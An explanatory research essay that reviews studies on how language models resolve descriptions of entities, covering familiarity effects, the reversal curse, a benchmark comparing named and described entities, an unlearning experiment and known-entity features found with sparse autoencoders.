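Researchers may be able to study shared storage without editing the model. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether edits spread further between facts with similar gradients. A gradient describes how to change each weight to make an answer more likely, so if two facts have similar gradients, training on one would also strengthen the other. For descriptions, a researcher could compare the gradients of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula" and "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is Lula". These will be somewhat similar just because both sentences end in the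 same word, so the researcher would also need to test a sentence about someone else whose mother is called Lula.

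## Familiar and obscure entities

Language models are trained on far more text about Stevie Wonder than about most singers, which should make him easier to identify from a description. But resolving "the singer of 'Superstition'" may also depend on how much of the training text is about the song, how often it mentions that Wonder sang it, and how often it uses that exact phrase. Researchers who study familiarity usually measure only one of these quantities, often with page views or link counts, and the others tend to vary with it.

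### Four kinds of familiarity

The starting entity, the described entity, the fact that links them and the phrase itself can differ in familiarity. The labels in this table are rough judgements, not counts.

| Description | Starting entity | Described entity | Linking fact | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The singer of "Superstition" | Famous | Famous (Stevie Wonder) | Well known | Common |
| The country of the International Graduate School of English | Obscure | Famous (South Korea) | Obscure | Rare |
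| Tom Cruise's mother | Famous | Obscure (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) | Fairly obscure | Fairly common |
| Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | Obscure | Famous (Tom Cruise) | Fairly obscure | Rare |
| The person by whom Microsoft was founded | Famous | Famous (Bill Gates) | Well known | Rare |

Each kind could matter for a different reason. If the starting entity is obscure, the early layers have few facts to add to its hidden state. If the linking fact is obscure, the model may never have learned it, even if both entities are famous. If the described entity is obscure, the model may identify it but recall little about it. A very common phrase, such as "the founder of Microsoft", may work almost like a second name, so the model doesn't have to look up a fact about Microsoft.

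The South Korean example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the test that includes the question about Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The researchers had two older models guess each university's country from its name alone, and discarded the university if either guess was right. This removed the University of Washington, for example, because "Washington" suggests the United States. They applied the same filter to people's countries of birth and kept cases such as Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

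The models in that test did far worse when the described entity was a year than when it was a country, even on questions where they knew both facts. Years such as 1984 are not rare in text, so the familiarity of the described entity can't fully explain the gap.

### The same fact in two directions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs (28% according to a figure caption), even though they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

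The gap is wider than the difference between these two percentages, because the second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. For these pairs, the fair comparison is 100% with 33%.

Models resolve "Tom Cruise's mother" more easily than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", even though the second description refers to the more famous person, so the fame of the described entity isn't decisive. Both descriptions rely on the same fact. The difference must therefore come from the starting entity, which is obscure in the harder direction, or from the phrase. Berglund and colleagues suspect the phrase, because texts seldom mention the parent before the celebrity.

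Their experiment with invented people separates these two explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), while others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). They paired the names and descriptions at random to avoid conflicts with facts the models had already learned, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains.

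The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions when the description had come first in training, but for none when the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than another invented name. The people and works were equally new to the model in both cases, and it had read each fact equally often. Berglund and colleagues also tried a larger dataset and added examples of other people in both orders, but neither helped. The models could reverse a fact only if it was in the prompt.

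A description has to lead to its entity, so reading a fact with the name first may not help a model resolve the description. Counting how often a work and its creator appear together could therefore overstate how familiar the useful form of the fact is. This hardly matters for Stevie Wonder, since plenty of texts mention him and his songs in both orders. It could matter a lot for a composer whose only biography begins with his name. (The experiment measured only what the models were likely to write, so it doesn't rule out some trace of the name in their hidden states.)

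The results for real celebrities are weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues call them tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But several Llama-1 models without such training also named a celebrity's parent far more readily than they named the celebrity when given the parent.

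These models are all old now, and their percentages are no guide to current ones. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li soon found the same effect in models they trained from scratch, so it isn't just a result of fine-tuning. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that the effect depends on how a model learns. GLM, which learns by filling in missing parts of a text, reached about 80% on one reversal test, compared with 0% for Llama. A different fine-tuning method then improved Llama's score by about 70 points. The failure therefore seems to come largely from training a model only to predict what follows. The models in most research on descriptions learned their facts this way.

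### Popular and obscure entities in ShadowBench

More recently, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *ShadowBench*. Each question gives a fact about an unnamed "subject" and asks which of four other facts is about the same subject. One question describes the subject as the founder of the space company Blue Origin, and the right option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. A model that identifies Jeff Bezos from the first fact can look for the option that describes him.

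The questions cover technology, tennis and acting. Maharjan and Liu ranked the entities in each field with a popularity score:

$$S = 0.5\,V + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,L$$

Here $V$, $R$ and $L$ are the entity's percentile ranks for Wikipedia page views, number of references and article length. Popular entities are in the top 10% and obscure ones in the bottom 10%. Even the obscure entities had articles of at least 15 sentences, so they are far from unknown.

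In early versions of the test, models could use pronouns, dates or phrases such as "Best Actress" to eliminate wrong options. In the final version, the wrong options describe entities from the same popularity group as the right one and within 25 years of it. If the right one is a person, the wrong options describe people of the same gender. As a control, Maharjan and Liu put the entity's name back into the question and changed nothing else.

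| Group | Claude, with name | Claude, description only | GPT-5.4, with name | GPT-5.4, description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 98.8% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Technology, obscure | 91.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Tennis, popular | 93.4% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 87.3% |
| Tennis, obscure | 84.8% | 79.1% | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Entertainers, popular | 99.1% | 98.5% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
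| Entertainers, obscure | 78.4% | 61.7% | 77.6% | 56.9% |

Claude's accuracy on descriptions of entertainers falls by about 37 points between the popular and obscure groups. It still falls by about 21 points when the question includes the name, so over half of the difference comes from Claude knowing less about obscure entertainers. The other 16 points arise because removing the name lowers accuracy more for obscure entertainers than for popular ones.

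That extra loss of accuracy varies a lot by field. In tennis, removing the name lowered Claude's accuracy by about 5 points for popular players and 6 points for obscure ones. The paper's detailed results show a drop of over 20% only for GPT-5.4 on obscure entertainers, although its abstract gives that figure for both GPT-5.4 and Claude. Claude's largest drop was 16.7 points.

### Small models without written reasoning

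Claude and GPT-5.4 could reason in writing before choosing an option. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two smallest models, were the only ones Maharjan and Liu tested both with and without written reasoning. The scores without written reasoning are more relevant to latent resolution, and they show no consistent advantage for popular entities.

| Group | Llama-3-8B, popular | Llama-3-8B, obscure | Qwen3-8B, popular | Qwen3-8B, obscure |
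|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 43% | 47% | 56% | 50% |
| Tennis | 34% | 40% | 42% | 47% |
| Entertainers | 33% | 38% | 40% | 33% |

Llama did slightly better on obscure entities than on familiar ones in all three fields, and Qwen did so in tennis. Several of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for popularity to have an effect. Maharjan and Liu suggest that famous tennis players are hard to tell apart because they share so many achievements, such as Grand Slam titles. If so, descriptions of a famous person can be less distinctive than descriptions of an obscure one.

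Maharjan and Liu then repeated the test with equal numbers of popular and obscure entities. Qwen now did better on popular players (55% against 48%), which weakens the tennis explanation. They call the advantage for popular entities in this version universal, but Llama still did better on obscure tennis players and entertainers when it answered without written reasoning. The tennis part had only 104 questions per group, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

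These scores also have no matching control that uses names instead of descriptions. The published comparison between names and descriptions uses results from the small models when they wrote out their reasoning.

### Whether the name is a special key

Maharjan and Liu conclude that a model's knowledge is "fundamentally lexically anchored", meaning that the model needs an entity's name to retrieve facts about it reliably. Their control doesn't establish this, because a question that describes its subject requires more knowledge than one that names it. The model has to know the fact that identifies the subject as well as the fact in the right option.

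We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a model knows each fact about a group of entities with probability $k$, and otherwise guesses among the four options. Suppose also that knowing one fact is independent of knowing another, and that the model can use every fact equally well in either direction. Then

$$\text{accuracy with name} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{accuracy with description} = k^2 + \frac{1-k^2}{4}$$

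Claude scored 78.4% on obscure entertainers when given the name, which gives $k = 0.71$. It would then know both facts about 51% of the time, and its expected accuracy when given the description would be 63.0%. Its actual accuracy was 61.7%.

The same calculation works well elsewhere. Testing Claude, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on the six groups gives 18 comparisons. Accuracy with the description was always within 6.4 points of the expected value, above it in nine comparisons and below it in nine. The need for a second fact could therefore account for most of the gap, even if names had no special role.

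The assumptions are crude, and some of the errors may cancel out. A model that has learned one fact about an actor has probably learned others, which would make the expected score too low. The reversal curse makes the last assumption doubtful, which would make the expected score too high. A model can also rule out options that it has learned are facts about other people. Still, the calculation shows that a gap of this size isn't good evidence for lexical anchoring.

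Maharjan and Liu checked by hand that each description fits only one entity, but a unique description can still be unhelpful to a model. A minor role in a forgotten film may identify exactly one actor, yet many more readers, and probably many more models, would recognize him by name. A fairer test would use only descriptions from which the model can already name the subject.

The popularity score also covers only the described entity. An obscure actor usually has obscure films, and texts seldom mention the link between them, so all four kinds of familiarity decrease together. To separate them, a researcher could describe obscure actors through their small roles in famous films, or famous actors through their obscure early work. Asking about more people would also help. The 1,164 questions about popular entertainers concern only 20 people, and each fact appears in many questions, so the results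 may depend heavily on who those 20 are.

### What written reasoning changes

The large models' results don't measure latent resolution alone, because written reasoning lets a model turn the description into a name. In the question about Blue Origin, Qwen wrote that the founder was Jeff Bezos and then looked for a fact about him. The prompt encouraged this with a worked example that named Marie Curie before giving the chosen option.

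Maharjan and Liu tested whether Qwen needed to write the name. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, which they regard as causal evidence that the model relies on the name. But they had chosen only questions that it got right the first time, so some decline was likely even without the instruction. They don't report rerunning the questions without it to measure that decline. The instruction might also have made the model's reasoning worse in other ways.

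The 63% figure is also well above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen could apparently match many facts without writing the name. It may have identified the subject internally or used another written description in place of the name. It could also have associated the two facts directly, for example if both mention rockets.

### Making a model forget an entity

Maharjan and Liu also used their questions to test unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. They trained Qwen3-8B to forget Elon Musk with 300 questions and answers that named him. They then asked it questions that described him without naming him, all of which the original model had solved by identifying him.

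| Qwen3-8B | Word overlap with right answers, asked by name | Correct, asked by description | Musk named in the reasoning | Correct on related entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 94% | 77% |
| Gradient difference | 0.28 | 69% | 90% | 74% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.11 | 65% | 92% | 76% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely. The other two methods are also designed to preserve the model's other knowledge. With all three methods, the model still named Musk in over 89% of its reasoning texts.

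Maharjan and Liu argue that the training blocked access through Musk's name but left the underlying knowledge in place. The knowledge does seem to have survived, but it is doubtful that the name was blocked. In one example, the model wrote "Elon Musk" and then recalled his connection with SolarCity, a solar company. Writing the name shouldn't have helped so much if the training had cut it off from the facts about him. The training may instead have suppressed answers to direct questions like those it used. Even that suppression was modest by one measure, since two of the three methods barely reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones, though they made the right answers much less probable. About a quarter of the answers about related entities also became wrong, so some of the decline on Musk was probably general damage.

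The results for other entities appear to depend on popularity. These figures are for negative preference optimization.

| Field | Popular, correct | Popular, named in the reasoning | Obscure, correct | Obscure, named in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Entertainment | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

Maharjan and Liu think the model identifies the subject and writes the name when the entity is popular. For obscure entities, they think it associates one fact directly with another. If they are right, this shortcut may let the model answer correctly about an obscure entity without representing the entity.

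The evidence for this difference is thin. The results cover only a few selected entities, and the figures for popular technology are the ones for Musk. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each group, and scores of 90%, 60% and 62.5% could come from as few as ten, five and eight questions. It also doesn't report how often the original model named the obscure entities. If it seldom did, the 0% may have nothing to do with unlearning. The swap experiments also showed that a model can represent an entity without writing its name. Maharjan and Liu acknowledge that their measure can miss this and suggest examining the model's internal representations.

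For the popular entertainers, the model named the subject in 76.7% of its reasoning texts but chose the right option only 36.6% of the time, so it must often have named the person and then failed to match the second fact. Similarly, Biran and colleagues could often decode the described entity from hidden states even when the model's answer was wrong.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model's hidden states also contain information about whether it recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a combination of a small number of features.

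They asked each model about the attributes of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. This measures what the model can recall, which is related to fame but not the same thing. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

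$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities for which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones. A feature that is active for 80% of known names and 10% of unknown names scores 0.7. The score for unknown entities is $f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$. In the smaller Gemma, the best features appeared around layer 9. Ferrando and colleagues concentrated on those that worked for all four types of entity.

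In the smaller Gemma, a known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-entity feature for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". They are far from perfect, though. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of them in the smaller Gemma and 76% in Llama, while the known-entity feature was active for 6% and 13%.

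These features also affect what the models do. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It even declined to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born, which it had answered correctly before. The model had also declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but when they strengthened the known-entity feature, it called him a professional baseball player and made up a date of birth.

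The likely mechanism involves attention heads that retrieve an entity's attributes from the last token of its name. These heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the known-entity feature on an unknown name increased it. The reduction was less reliable in the larger Gemma model, where the main unknown-entity feature had a clearly greater effect than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

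An obscure starting entity could therefore prevent a model from resolving a description. If the unknown-entity feature is active at "Pfeiffer" in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", the model may retrieve less from her name at later tokens, even though her son, Tom Cruise, is famous. This is only a prediction, because Ferrando and colleagues asked about entities by name and report no test on descriptions.

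Lindsey and colleagues found a corresponding circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which known-entity features suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. The circuit helps explain when the model answers a question, but not how it might recognise an entity from a description. The same paper's Dallas prompts contain a description, but the researchers used them to trace features for Texas, not features for recognising an entity.

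A test on descriptions would need to separate the entity named in the description from the entity described. In "the singer of 'Superstition'", a known-entity feature could be active at the end of the title only because the model recognises the song. "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" would work better because each pairs a famous entity with an obscure one. Researchers could compare the features at the end of each name with those at "mother" and "son". If the features follow the described entity, the known-entity feature should be active at "son" but not at "mother", provided the model can resolve both descriptions.

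### Relating internal recall to training frequency

It is hard to find studies that directly compare how often an entity appeared in training with how strongly a description brings it up inside a model. Experiments with controlled training come closest, but they vary the kind or amount of training, not how well known an entity is. Karmim and colleagues found that models answered two-hop questions well only about people who had appeared in two-hop statements. In the eight-layer model from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the described entity became clearly readable only after the model had stopped relying on memorised answers.

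The two-hop prompts that Yang and colleagues published in 2024 would be a good starting point for comparing famous and little-known entities, since they include both. But comparing the raw recall scores would be misleading, because "Stevie" is more likely than a rare name in almost any text. Recall could therefore appear stronger for famous people even if the model resolved none of the descriptions.

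It would be better to measure how much the right starting entity raises the score compared with another one:

$$\Delta = \text{EntRec}(\text{the singer of "Superstition"}) - \text{EntRec}(\text{the singer of "Thriller"})$$

Both terms are scores for "Stevie", so its general frequency largely cancels out. If "Stevie" scores −6 after the first description and −10 after the second, then $\Delta$ is 4. A singer with a rarer name might score −11 and −15 and also get 4. A researcher could then estimate how $\Delta$ depends on all four kinds of familiarity:

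$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log n_{\text{start}} + \beta_2 \log n_{\text{described}} + \beta_3 \log n_{\text{link}} + \beta_4 \log n_{\text{phrase}}$$

Each $n$ is the number of times the item appears in the training text, plus one so that the logarithm is defined when an item never appears. The coefficients $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ estimate the effect of each kind of familiarity with the others held constant. Estimating them requires a model whose training data is public, and enough descriptions like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", in which one kind of familiarity is high and another is low. If every famous singer in the data also had famous songs, the two effects could not be separated.

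The researcher would also need to count the two orders of each fact separately, because of the reversal curse. They should also report results separately for descriptions the model can resolve when asked directly and those it can't. Otherwise, a strong effect of familiarity might mean only that the model never learned who sang the obscure songs.
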